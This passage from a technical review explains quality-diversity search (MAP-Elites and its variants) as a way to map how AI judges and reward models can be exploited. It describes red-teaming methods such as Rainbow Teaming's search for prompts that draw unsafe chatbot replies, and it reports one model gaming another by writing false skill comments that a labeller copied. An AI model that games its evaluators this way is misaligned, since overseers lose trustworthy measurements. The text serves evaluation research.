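| 1 | Seed | Policy number, one sentence | 1.0 | Stores it | Keeps it |
| 2 | Seed | Restated complaint, one sentence | 0.4 | Stores it | Discards it |
| 3 | No. 1 | Policy number, two or three | 3.0 | Stores it | Keeps it, discards No. 1 |
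| 4 | No. 2 | Callback, one sentence | 0.8 | Stores it | Discards it |
| 5 | No. 4 | Callback, one sentence | 2.2 | Replaces No. 4 | Discards it |
| 6 | No. 3 | Policy number, two or three | 2.6 | Discards it | Discards it |
| 7 | No. 2 | Restated complaint, four or more | 0.0 | Stores it | Discards it |

The MAP-Elites archive then looks like this.

| | One sentence | Two or three | Four or more |
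|---|---|---|---|
| Policy number | 1.0 | 3.0 | empty |
| Callback | 2.2 | empty | empty |
| Restated complaint | 0.4 | empty | 0.0 |

The search has tested something in five of the nine cells, so visitation coverage is 56%. One of the five holds a harmless edit, so exploit coverage is four of nine, or 44%. The QD-score, the sum of the elites' fitness, is 1.0 + 3.0 + 2.2 + 0.4 + 0.0, or 6.6.

The hill-climber ends with one exploit, which scores 3.0, so its coverage would be 11% and its QD-score 3.0. That exploit stops working once the developer fixes the policy-number fault, but the archive still has the false promise of a callback, which the hill-climber found and discarded.

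Part of this difference comes only from how results are recorded. A developer could log every candidate the hill-climber tests and afterwards keep the best one in each cell. Mouret and Clune did this for the algorithms they compared with MAP-Elites, which makes the comparison fair. With such a log, the hill-climber would have the same archive as MAP-Elites after these seven evaluations. But a real hill-climber would not have made all seven, because it had already discarded the parents of Nos. 4, 5 and 7. After No. 3 it would have gone on varying policy numbers. Any advantage MAP-Elites keeps when both searches are logged this way must come from its wider choice of parents.

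Mouret and Clune first tested MAP-Elites by evolving small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina, mapping the networks by wiring cost and modularity. With 20 runs per algorithm and equal numbers of evaluations, MAP-Elites covered more cells and found better networks than a single-objective evolutionary algorithm. The results were preliminary, and the task tends to lead optimizers into dead ends. Random sampling came second on coverage, ahead of the optimizer, so a QD search of a judge should have to beat both random sampling and an attack.

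### Variants and the problems they solve

Most later algorithms keep this loop and change only how they produce new candidates, according to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026). Two older methods differ more from the loop.

Novelty search ignores fitness altogether. It favors candidates whose descriptors are far from those of their $k$ nearest neighbors among the candidates already seen:

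$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert b(x) - b(x_j)\rVert$$

Novelty search helps when fitness is misleading, so that small, steady improvements lead to a poor local optimum. But if used on a judge, it would collect varied replies whether or not the judge had scored them wrongly.

Novelty search with local competition adds a second goal, beating the 15 nearest neighbors on fitness. Lehman and Stanley, who introduced it in 2011, argued that it makes little sense to have bacteria and bears compete on speed. The method needs no grid, because each candidate's neighbors define its region, but the search is less predictable. Mouret and Clune point out that the population can rush into a sparse area, fill it, and then move back to the area it left. Early in a run, a candidate's nearest neighbors may also be very different from it, so the competition isn't really local. MAP-Elites avoids both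 problems and only has to look up one cell for each candidate.

Grids become unmanageable when a map has many features. With five divisions per feature, two features give 25 cells and six give 15,625, more than many searches could visit. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, let the developer set the number of cells directly. Their program scatters many random points over the map and groups them around, say, 1,000 centers. It moves each center to the middle of its group, regroups the points, and repeats until the centers are well spread. A new candidate belongs to the cell with the nearest center. But the cells get larger as features are added, and Nikolaidis warns that a search's new candidates may then all land in the same cell.

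Other variants improve the random change in step 4. For candidates that consist of numbers, MAP-Elites usually adds noise of a fixed size, equally in all directions. CMA-ES, a strong single-objective optimizer, instead draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and shifts and stretches the distribution toward the best. CMA-ME, which Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, runs several such searches that share one archive. In its main version, it ranks candidates by how much they improve the archive:

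$$\Delta = f(x') - f(x_{\text{elite}})$$

CMA-ME gives the highest rank to candidates that fill an empty cell. It was tested on strategies for the card game Hearthstone, with a map of 10,000 cells and 50,000 evaluations per run. CMA-ME filled 29% of the cells, compared with 21% for MAP-Elites and 16% for CMA-ES. Its best strategy won 64% of games, compared with 49% for MAP-Elites and 43% for CMA-ES.

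CMA-ME can leave a good region too soon. In an example from Nikolaidis, five candidates in a row land in the same cell with a fitness of 100. The first improves the archive by 100 and the others by nothing, so the search moves away. CMA-MAE, from *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), compares each candidate with a threshold $t$ that rises more slowly:

$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f(x')$$

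With $\alpha = 0.5$, the five improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays in the region longer. The method behaves like CMA-ME when $\alpha = 1$ and like CMA-ES when $\alpha = 0$. A candidate can now enter a cell without being the best found there, so the program has to track the best separately, as *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) notes.

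CMA-MAE's slower-rising threshold would also help with a judge that only outputs "pass" or "fail". With such a judge, all successful exploits have the same fitness, so once CMA-ME has filled the cells within its reach, it has no signal for where to search next. In CMA-MAE, each visit to a cell raises that cell's threshold, which steers the search toward less-visited cells.

Gradient-based versions such as CMA-MEGA go further. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the candidate would change the fitness or a feature. CMA-MEGA combines them:

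$$x' = x + c_0 \nabla f(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \nabla b_j(x)$$

It then searches over the few coefficients $c$ rather than all the numbers that make up $x$. According to Nikolaidis, it outperformed CMA-ME and MAP-Elites by orders of magnitude on standard test problems. But it needs gradients for both the fitness and the descriptor, which developers can't get from a judge they can only query.

CMA-ME and its successors have trouble with text because it consists of words, not numbers. A common solution is to keep plain MAP-Elites and have a language model write the variations. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), the program puts a few example texts, including a stored elite, into a prompt, and the model writes a similar one. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer's memory.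 The model changed a stored program 90% of the time and wrote a new one the other 10%. Four different models that exchanged their best programs together filled 80.6% of the cells, compared with 63.0% for one model with the same total number of calls. A map of a judge's failures would probably also depend on the model that writes the variations, as BiasScope's list of biases depended on its helper.

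### Lucky scores

MAP-Elites evaluates each candidate only once, which is risky if the judge might score the same reply 6 one time and 7 the next. Because each cell keeps its highest score, the archive accumulates scores that are high by chance. If a judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the search tries 20 edits in the same cell that have no real effect on the score, the highest-scoring edit will appear to gain about 0.9 points on average. The archive will then show an exploit where there is none. More searching makes this worse, because a new candidate replaces the stored one only if it scores higher.

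Researchers measure how much of an archive is due to luck by re-evaluating every elite many times and building a corrected archive from the averages or medians. Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022) did this with 50 new evaluations per elite in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, MAP-Elites lost up to 80% of both its coverage and its QD-score after the correction. Coverage fell because descriptors can be noisy too. A candidate that lands in the wrong cell by chance can make an empty cell look filled, and it may displace a candidate that belonged there. The same could happen in a search for a judge's failures if a language model labels the type of each edit and sometimes mislabels one.

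*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) reports that MAP-Elites did worse than a purely random search in one walking task, once both archives were corrected. The random search never builds on its elites, so it has fewer chances to accumulate lucky scores.

One remedy is to evaluate every candidate several times before placing it, but the search can then test fewer candidates. With 1,024 evaluations and 32 per candidate, it can test only 32. Flageat and Cully found that this approach was often no better than plain MAP-Elites. They suspect that repeated evaluation rejects unreliable early candidates that would have led to better ones later.

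Re-evaluating only the candidates the archive keeps takes fewer evaluations than re-evaluating every candidate. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) presents Extract-ME, which uses a quarter of each round's evaluations for this. In a round of 128 evaluations, 96 go to new candidates and 32 to candidates already in the archive. Extract-ME removes those archived candidates, evaluates them again, adds the results to their earlier ones, and puts them back wherever their updated estimates place them. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so another can take over if the elite scored well only by luck. At equal budgets, Extract-ME matched the best existing method on every task and beat all existing methods on the four-legged robot.

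A developer who re-evaluates exploits should average the changes in score before setting negative ones to zero. If the developer set them to zero first, the harmless edit in the example above would keep an average gain of about 0.2 points however often it was tested. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score doesn't need this correction, although the verifier or the model that labels the edits may still be noisy. Re-evaluation doesn't correct a verifier's systematic errors, because they recur every time.

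### Why a higher QD-score can mislead

QD-score combines the number of filled cells with the fitness in them, so it can rise even when a search has found no new exploits. This happens most easily if the developer uses the judge's raw score as fitness instead of the gain. In the refund example, the five elites have raw scores of 6.0, 8.0, 7.2, 5.4 and 5.0, which add up to 31.6. If the search then fills the four empty cells with harmless edits that leave the judge's score at 5.0, the QD-score rises by 63% to 51.6. With the gain as fitness, the QD-score would stay at 6.6.

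Even when zero fitness means harmless, many weak results can produce a higher QD-score than a few strong ones. Fontaine and colleagues compared two versions of CMA-ME on a mathematical test problem with 100 variables. One version searched in random directions across the map and filled 28% of the cells, while the other searched for improvements and filled 21%. The random-direction version had a 23% higher QD-score, although its average elite was about 9% less fit. Fewer, stronger results can also produce the higher score. When Donaghy and Rastogi replaced one model with four copies of it, keeping the total number of calls the same, QD-score rose by 46% while coverage fell from 63.0% to 59.0%.

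An archive profile separates the two effects by counting the cells whose fitness reaches a threshold, for every threshold. Suppose one archive has two exploits scoring 3 points each and another has six scoring 1 point each. Both have a QD-score of 6. At a threshold of 2 points, the first archive has two cells and the second has none. At half a point, the first still has two and the second has six. Which archive is better depends on how large an error the developer is worried about.

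A fair comparison with an ordinary attack also requires placing the results of both methods on the same grid before computing coverage and QD-score, as *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does for every method it compares. If the attack returns a hundred variants of one exploit, each worth 3 points, adding up their fitness would give it a score of 300. On the grid, the attack gets 3 points if all the variants land in one cell.

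The QD-score still depends on the grid. Splitting each cell of a map in two can double the score, because two versions of the same exploit may then count separately. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) also reports the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct behaviors without using cells. For ten candidates, it ranges from one if their descriptors are identical to ten if the descriptors have nothing in common. But it compares only descriptors, so it can still count one fault several times.

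Vassiliades and colleagues objected to coverage and QD-score because neither measures whether an archive has the kind of diversity its user needs. To test for that diversity, they ran a search that collected programs for steering a robot through a maze. They then blocked different openings, leaving only one route to the goal each time, and checked whether any program in the archive could still steer the robot there. The equivalent test for a judge would be to repair one fault at a time and count how many exploits in the archive still work.

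## Why keeping diverse intermediate solutions can find more failures

If a hill-climber logs everything it tests, MAP-Elites can only do better through the parents it keeps. Those parents should help, mainly because following the score can lead a search into a dead end and sampling at random leaves parts of a map almost unexplored.

### Deception and stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if it misleads a search by "actively pointing the wrong way" (quoted in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, 2012). Their standard example is a maze in which a simulated robot scores higher the closer it gets to the goal. A robot in a dead end right behind the goal scores well. The correct route first leads away from the goal, so a search that keeps only the highest scorers discards the robots that take it.

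Those discarded robots are stepping stones, weak solutions from which a search can reach strong ones. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) points out that nobody knows in advance which solutions will be stepping stones, and that successive ones may not look more and more like the final solution. In the search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, one similar series of solutions reached wide spacing through two features that the reward model penalized.

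Suppose the refund judge takes off a point when a reply names a law without a reference, but adds three when the reply also invents a case number. A hill-climber rejects the edit that names the law, and may never try adding the case number. MAP-Elites stores the edited reply with a fitness of zero if its cell is empty, and may later add the case number to it.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared methods on mazes of increasing difficulty, with 100 runs each. In a very hard maze, objective-based search never found the goal, while novelty search found it 85 times. In the hardest maze, objective-based search and random search both failed every time, and novelty search succeeded 48 times.

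These mazes were built to be deceptive, and a robot's position in a maze is an unusually good descriptor. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) warns that diversity alone isn't enough when the search space is unbounded or the descriptor is unrelated to what the user wants. The space of possible texts is practically unbounded, and a poorly chosen descriptor for a judge would be unrelated to the failures the user wants to find.

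A search can also escape a dead end without explicitly maintaining diversity. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) presents one such method for solving deceptive problems. *BONSAI* (2026), a search that improves written instructions for AI agents, picks parent documents for their potential to produce better versions. It kept improving even though 58% of its visits went to five documents. When the researchers made it pick parents by raw score instead, it peaked early and stalled.

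An archive can still discard useful intermediate solutions. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, trained controllers for all 1,305,840 viable bodies in a small space of simulated soft robots, so they knew roughly how good each body could be. They then ran three evolutionary algorithms, including MAP-Elites, that evolved bodies and controllers together. All three sometimes got stuck on a body one change away from a better one. A new body inherits a controller tuned to the old body, so it moves badly at first and the algorithm discards it. A map of a judge's failures has the same weakness, because a crude version of a new trick loses to a polished version of an old one if both land in the same cell.

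The same study found some evidence for stepping stones. Some controllers that had evolved across several bodies performed better than any the researchers could train for the final body alone.

### Why random sampling leaves gaps

Fontaine and Nikolaidis call the second problem behavior space distortion. Inputs drawn evenly from all possible inputs can land very unevenly on the map. In their test of a robot arm, the simulated person steers through five points on the way to a bottle, and each point shifts sideways by a random distance $d_i$ of up to 5 cm. One axis of the map measures the total deviation from a straight path:

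$$v = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + d_4^2 + d_5^2}$$

The value of $v$ ranges from 0 to about 11 cm but is usually around 6 cm, because it is small only when all five shifts are small at once. The range below 1 cm covers almost a tenth of the axis, but only about one random draw in 19,000 lands there, so a random search with 10,000 tests would probably miss it. This range includes the arm's surprising failure with nearly perfect input.

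Text has the same problem. If a program flips a coin to decide whether to edit each of a reply's ten sentences, it edits four to six of them about two thirds of the time, and all ten only once in 1,024 tries. In MAP-Elites, a rare reply with nine edits gets as many offspring as a common one with five, and some of the nine-edit reply's offspring may have ten edits.

However, a developer could fix this case without MAP-Elites by choosing the number of edits first and then the sentences. The same method would work for the deviation of the robot's path. Distortion is a stronger argument for MAP-Elites when a feature can only be measured after the text is written, such as a classifier's rating of how confident the text sounds.

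### The robot-assistance experiment

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and CMA-ES, the single-objective optimizer, on three maps. One axis was always the distance between bottles, and the other was either the person's deviation or their "rationality", an estimate of how consistently they steer toward the bottle they want. Each method tested 10,000 scenarios per run, and all the results were placed on the same grid. The table shows coverage and QD-score, averaged over five runs.

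| Map | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bottles, distance and rationality | 22.3%; 3,464 | 24.8%; 4,540 | 62.8%; 10,128 |
| Two bottles, distance and deviation | 48.4%; 7,782 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 63.0%; 11,216 |
| Three bottles, distance and deviation | 41.9%; 7,586 | 34.5%; 7,265 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

MAP-Elites won clearly on both measures. Random search beat CMA-ES on the two maps with deviation as an axis.

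Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average time the arm took in the stored scenarios. For CMA-ES, this was about 7.3, 7.6 and 8.4 seconds on the three maps, compared with 6.4, 7.1 and 7.8 for MAP-Elites. So CMA-ES found more severe failures on average, but MAP-Elites had the higher QD-score because it filled more cells. The coverage figures count every cell the search reached, whether or not it held a real failure. Counting only the cells with real failures would be a more direct test.

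After replaying the failures stored in the map and reading the program's code, the researchers found a cause. The program became too confident about any bottle the arm was close to. When they removed one term from its cost function, the arm reached the right bottle in both examples they examined. They also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm.

A developer could instead run a separate attack for every cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis cite earlier work in which variants of MAP-Elites beat this approach when each separate attack used CMA-ES and both approaches had the same total budget.

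Still, MAP-Elites missed some failures. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with a neural network that predicted how each scenario would turn out, so the search could try many scenarios with little compute before simulating any. With 10,000 simulations, this search found failures where the person steered almost perfectly and the bottles were far apart, while MAP-Elites had found none under those conditions.

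### What theorists have proved

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidates overall. Both start from random candidates, make the same kind of random changes, and can hold the same number of candidates. They differ only in which candidates they keep.

The task is to choose at most $k$ of $n$ items to maximize a function $f$. The theorem applies when adding an item never lowers $f$ and each item adds less the more items have already been chosen. MAP-Elites uses a map with one axis, the number of items chosen. On average, it needs at most on the order of $n^2(\log n + k)$ evaluations to reach $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for this whole class of problems.

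The proof follows a path across the cells. From any stored set $x$, some single item closes at least $1/k$ of the gap to the best value:

$$f(x \cup \{v\}) - f(x) \ge \frac{1}{k}\big(\text{OPT} - f(x)\big)$$

The search eventually adds that item, and the resulting set goes into the next cell unless that cell already holds a set at least as good. After $k$ such steps, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the gap remains, which is less than 37%.

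The other algorithm can get stuck. Suppose a network has 110 hubs and 190 stations, with a link between every hub and every station, and the task is to choose 110 points that touch as many links as possible. The 110 hubs touch all 20,900 links, while any 110 stations touch 12,100. Swapping one station for a hub lowers the total to 12,071, and the total doesn't rise above 12,100 until more than 30 have been swapped. If all the algorithm's candidates are sets of 110 stations, it has to make all those swaps in one step to improve. MAP-Elites also has a cell for sets of one point, where a hub with 190 links beats a station with 110, and it can build larger sets from that hub.

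Qian and colleagues prove that the expected time for the other algorithm to escape grows exponentially on networks like this. This doesn't show that a typical run gets stuck, because the proof relies on a very unlikely start, in which one initial candidate is a set of stations, all the others break the size limit, and copies of that one then fill the population. The wait after such a start is so long that it dominates the average on large enough networks. With the proportions in this example, the proof's formula gives a meaningful bound only for networks with more than about 200 million points.

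Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, cite a stronger contrast for strings of $n$ bits where changing any 0 to a 1 always improves the score. On some such functions, a simple evolutionary algorithm that changes too many bits at once needs exponential time with high probability. MAP-Elites, with one cell for each possible number of 1s, needs at most on the order of $n^2 \log n$ evaluations.

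They also analyze an easy problem, where the score is the number of 1s in an $n$-bit string. A search with a single cell finds the best string in about $n \log n$ evaluations, while MAP-Elites needs about $n^2 \log n$ to fill its map, or roughly 100 times as many for 100 bits, ignoring constant factors. Even a full map can hold poor elites, because finding the best string in a cell can take exponential time.

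For a judge, the items could be tricks and $f$ the total gain from using them together. The first theorem applies if no trick ever lowers the score and each adds less when combined with others. Real judges break both assumptions. For example, o3-mini marked answers down for special characters that raised scores elsewhere. The theorem is also about finding one strong combination, not many separate faults.

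### Why no search is better in general

By the no-free-lunch theorem, no search method has a general advantage. If every possible scoring function is equally likely, a search can't use the scores it has observed to predict the scores of untried inputs. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that any algorithm then loses to random search on as many functions as it wins, once wins and losses are weighted by size. Even a search that moves toward lower scores does as well on average as one that moves toward higher scores.

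Real judges aren't random functions, so some searches can do better than others on them. MAP-Elites should help if small edits usually change a judge's score only a little, if weak exploits in one cell lie close to strong ones in another, and if the axes separate different faults. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular judge has these properties.

In some experiments, diversity didn't help. *Zoom, Don't Wander* (2026) tested search methods on software engineering problems with only 200 evaluations each. Random sampling tied with or beat two methods that maintain diversity, NSGA-II on 71% of the datasets and SPEA2 on 68%. A method that concentrated on one promising region tied with or beat them on about 85%. NSGA-II and SPEA2 look for trade-offs between several goals and don't fill a map, so this isn't direct evidence against MAP-Elites. But it is still relevant to a developer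 who can make only a few hundred calls to an expensive judge. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different algorithm, which kept the most diverse candidates of the four tested but improved little late in the run.

### Images that fool classifiers

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes one of the first uses of MAP-Elites against a learned evaluator. The search targeted two image classifiers: AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and LeNet, which recognizes handwritten digits. The archive had one cell per class, and fitness was the network's confidence that an image belonged to that class. A new image replaced the stored one in any class where it scored higher.

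The researchers represented images in two ways. In the first, evolution changed individual pixels and produced images resembling television static. In the second, it changed a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, and produced regular patterns.

After 200 generations, LeNet's median confidence was 99.99% whether the search changed pixels or used patterns, although the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool by changing pixels: after 20,000 generations, its median confidence was only 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. With patterns, its median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

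The images varied more than the researchers expected. Many contained a distinctive feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often had similar images within one run, but other runs found different images for the same classes. So there were several ways to fool the network for each class, and a single archive with one image per class didn't contain them all.

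Some images also fooled other networks. The researchers evolved images on one AlexNet-style network and tested them on another with the same design but different random starting weights. The two networks chose the same class for 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. Averaging the confidence of three different networks made fooling harder, though evolution still reached 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 classes.

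The researchers then added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class and trained new networks. This didn't help LeNet, and after 15 rounds evolution was still finding new images with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. The researchers suspect that fooling images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

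The study shows that an archive can collect failures across most regions of a learned evaluator's output, but not that the archive was necessary. Nguyen and colleagues mention that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results, though it took more computation than MAP-Elites. Following the network's gradient also produced mostly unrecognizable images, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

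### A controlled comparison on DNA

To isolate the effect of diversity, a study should compare two searches that differ only in whether they preserve diverse solutions. Medina and Benton (2026), in *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes*, came close to this in a search for motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Their fitness function, like a judge's score, was an imperfect measure of what they wanted. It rewarded patterns common in strongly bound DNA, but it couldn't reliably distinguish the target protein's motif from those of closely related proteins.

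MAP-Elites used a map of 625 cells, and the baseline kept the 625 fittest candidates overall. Both methods used the same fitness function, kind of random changes and number of evaluations per round. The researchers ran each method 30 times on each of five proteins, with three different maps for MAP-Elites. The table shows how many runs produced at least one motif that matched the target better than any other known motif.

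| Protein | Baseline | MAP-Elites, depending on the map |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 30 | 29 or 30 |
| HNF4A | 0 | 29 or 30 |
| RXRA | 16 | 29 or 30 |
| YY1 | 0 | 16 to 29 |
| JUND | 0 | 13 to 23 |

Diversity made a large difference for four proteins and none for CTCF. CTCF has only one close competitor, and the fitness function could distinguish the two. For the other four proteins, the baseline usually converged on one motif, often the wrong one.

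An archive with hundreds of elites has many chances to include one good match, so the researchers also compared only the ten fittest motifs that were clearly distinct. In this comparison, the target was the closest match in at most 13% of MAP-Elites runs for the four harder proteins. It was still among the significant matches in 47% to 100% of those runs, compared with 0% to 57% of baseline runs.

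The archives also contained only about two to ten distinct motifs, even though they filled 84% to 88% of their cells with more than 500 elites. An archive of a judge's failures could likewise have hundreds of filled cells but only a few failure modes. MEME, a standard motif-finding tool, also recovered the target's signal for all five proteins and listed five to nine distinct motifs per run. So MAP-Elites beat a search not designed for variety, but not an established tool that returns several answers.

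The 30 runs per method make these results more reliable than many comparisons of this kind. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared three searches driven by language models on a geometry problem. AdaEvolve had the best expected result with one run, but EvoX overtook it with forty runs.

### Open-endedness and the limits of a grid

Some researchers want searches that never run out of discoveries. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) calls a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. In its example, a student reads one laboratory's papers. The work is novel if, after any paper, a later one will surprise the student more, and learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the next. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes that this definition excludes television noise,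 which is unpredictable but not learnable. A hundred exploits that differ only in their invented policy numbers are not novel, because they stop being surprising after the first few.

A fixed grid can't be open-ended by the definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), which requires a process to keep producing things that are new to the observer, however long it has run, and therefore to produce infinitely many distinct things. The refund map has nine cells. If the judge gives whole-number scores up to 10 and a plain reply gets 5, the gain can only be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Each cell can then accept at most six elites, each better than the last, so the archive can change at most 54 times. There may be many more exploits than the archive can hold.

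A search can continue for longer if its target changes. *DéjàQ* (2026), which its title describes as open-ended, uses a finite grid to evolve training questions for a language model. As the model learns, questions that were once hard become easy, and others can take their place. In the Core War experiments of Donaghy and Rastogi, the best program from each round joins the opponents for the next. When four different language models shared their best programs, 42% to 48% of the programs a model received landed in cells that were empty in its own archive. With four copies of one model, the share was 9% to 35%. This suggests that varied models help a search keep finding new kinds of program, but every version used MAP-Elites, so the experiment doesn't show what the archive itself contributed.

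These experiments can't show that a search would keep finding new failures forever, because they all stopped after a limited number of rounds. A developer testing a judge may not need endless discovery anyway, since a fixed map makes it easier to compare versions of the judge. People can also add new axes after studying the failures. In the robot study, no axis measured whether one bottle stood behind the other, but Fontaine and Nikolaidis noticed that pattern when they replayed the failures, and they suggest making it an axis in the next search.

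## Deciding that the judge is wrong

A high score from the target judge is not evidence of a fault, because the answer may deserve it. The refund example assumed a verifier that could identify edits that didn't improve a reply. In practice, the developer has to build that verifier, and the search will exploit its mistakes as readily as the judge's.

### What the exploit gain counts

The exploit gain of Shihab and Afrin is the rise in the target judge's score, counted only if a correct answer became wrong. Written with the verifier's verdict $q$, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, it is

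$$\ell = \mathbf{1}\{q(x)=1,\ q(x')=0\}\times\big[S(x')-S(x)\big]_+$$

An edit counts as an exploit if its gain is above a threshold $\xi$. Shihab and Afrin mostly used $\xi = 0$, but they advise developers to set it higher, since numerical noise alone can raise a score slightly.

Suppose a customer returns a $120 item and the shop keeps a 15% fee, so the correct refund is $102. The judge scores a correct reply 0.78, and the search tries four edits.

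| Edit | Refund stated | Judge's score | Verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount, plus two sentences of "checking" | $108 | 0.91 | Wrong | 0.13 |
| Correct amount, plus the same two sentences | $102 | 0.93 | Correct | 0 |
| Wrong amount only | $108 | 0.74 | Wrong | 0 |
| "Roughly a hundred dollars" | Unreadable | 0.95 | Not counted | 0 |

Only the first edit is an exploit. The second suggests the judge also rewards padding in correct replies, but the formula doesn't count this because the answer is still right. The vague reply scores zero because Shihab and Afrin treat any answer their program can't parse as a failed candidate. This rule prevents some false alarms but may miss real exploits.

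A small fault in the verifier could change the winner. Suppose it takes the last number in a reply as the answer, and the padded correct reply ends by mentioning the $18 fee. The verifier would mark that reply wrong and give it a gain of 0.15. If both padded replies belong to the same cell, the false exploit would replace the real one.

Faulty measurement can also make a judge look sound. When Shihab and Afrin ran their search on a Skywork reward model, their program couldn't read the model's step scores and returned zero every time, so the search found no exploits. They rightly excluded the run. A developer can catch this by first running the program on a few answers with known scores.

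### Four kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What it can detect | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer check | A wrong final answer | Almost nothing, given a reference answer | Misreads the answer, or passes bad reasoning that ends in the right one |
| Edit that shouldn't change the verdict | A score that depends on something irrelevant | The edit and another call to the judge | The edit changed the quality after all |
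| Planted flaw | A known defect that the judge overlooks | The edit and another call to the judge | The flaw does no harm, or is unlike real mistakes |
| Stronger judge or people | Any fault they can recognize | More model calls, or a person's time | Shared biases, disagreement, lack of expertise |

Exact checking is the most reliable of the four where it applies, but it covers only the final answer. Shihab and Afrin suggest having people read a sample of edited solutions to see whether the added steps make sense.

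Testing a judge with edits that shouldn't change its verdict requires no reference answer. If adding a confident phrase to an answer raises its score, at least one of the two scores is wrong. EST-PRM, an earlier test of process reward models that Shihab and Afrin discuss, uses edits of this kind, such as adding unnecessary steps. This method can't show which score is wrong, and it misses any fault that affects both versions equally. For example, a judge that never checks policy numbers would pass if both versions cited the same invented number.

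A developer who plants a flaw in a response knows which version is worse. In one control experiment, Shihab and Afrin added 2 to the last number in each solution, so any rise in score had to come from their other changes. But planted flaws only test for mistakes that someone has thought of.

A stronger judge is the most flexible option, and the search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B used one to compute $J(A)$. Running a stronger judge can also take up much of the search's compute. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make chatbots give unsafe replies. Each round took two model calls to write a prompt, one to get the chatbot's reply, and four to compare that reply with the stored one. Checking used 8,000 of the 14,000 batched calls in a run of 2,000 rounds. A developer can reduce the compute spent on checking by using a low-compute verifier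 on every candidate and a high-compute one only on those about to enter the archive.

### When the search exploits its verifier

In an early version of Rainbow Teaming, a prompt's fitness was a safety classifier's estimated probability that the chatbot's reply was unsafe. According to Mikayel Samvelyan's first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the search produced prompts so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the chatbot. The classifier began to call safe replies unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't elicit unsafe replies.

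Samvelyan and colleagues switched to a language model that reads two replies and picks the more harmful one. It judges each pair several times, in both orders, and the majority decides. They compared this version of the search with one that used the score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The score-based version had a higher success rate according to Llama Guard but a lower one according to GPT-4, which neither version had optimized against. It also stopped improving early, because once a prompt reached the maximum score of 1.0, nothing could replace it.

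The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from comparing pairs, because the comparisons also used a different evaluating model, Llama 2 70B. A comparison always produces a winner, even when both replies are safe, so the developer still needs to check separately whether the winner is a real failure.

A search can also exploit the model that assigns candidates to cells. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that fills an archive with programming puzzles requiring different skills. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that falsely listed advanced skills for its simple puzzles, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. Most cells filled up, although the puzzles were not really diverse. Showing the labeling model only the code fixed this.

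### Why errors can fill the map

Even a fairly accurate verifier can fill an archive with false exploits. Suppose it wrongly marks 2% of harmless edits as damaging, each of those edits raises the judge's score a little, and the search tries 50 harmless edits in every cell. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false exploit in a given cell is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

On a map of 25 cells, about 16 would contain a false exploit at some point. A hill-climber using the same verifier would return one result, which a person could check in a minute.

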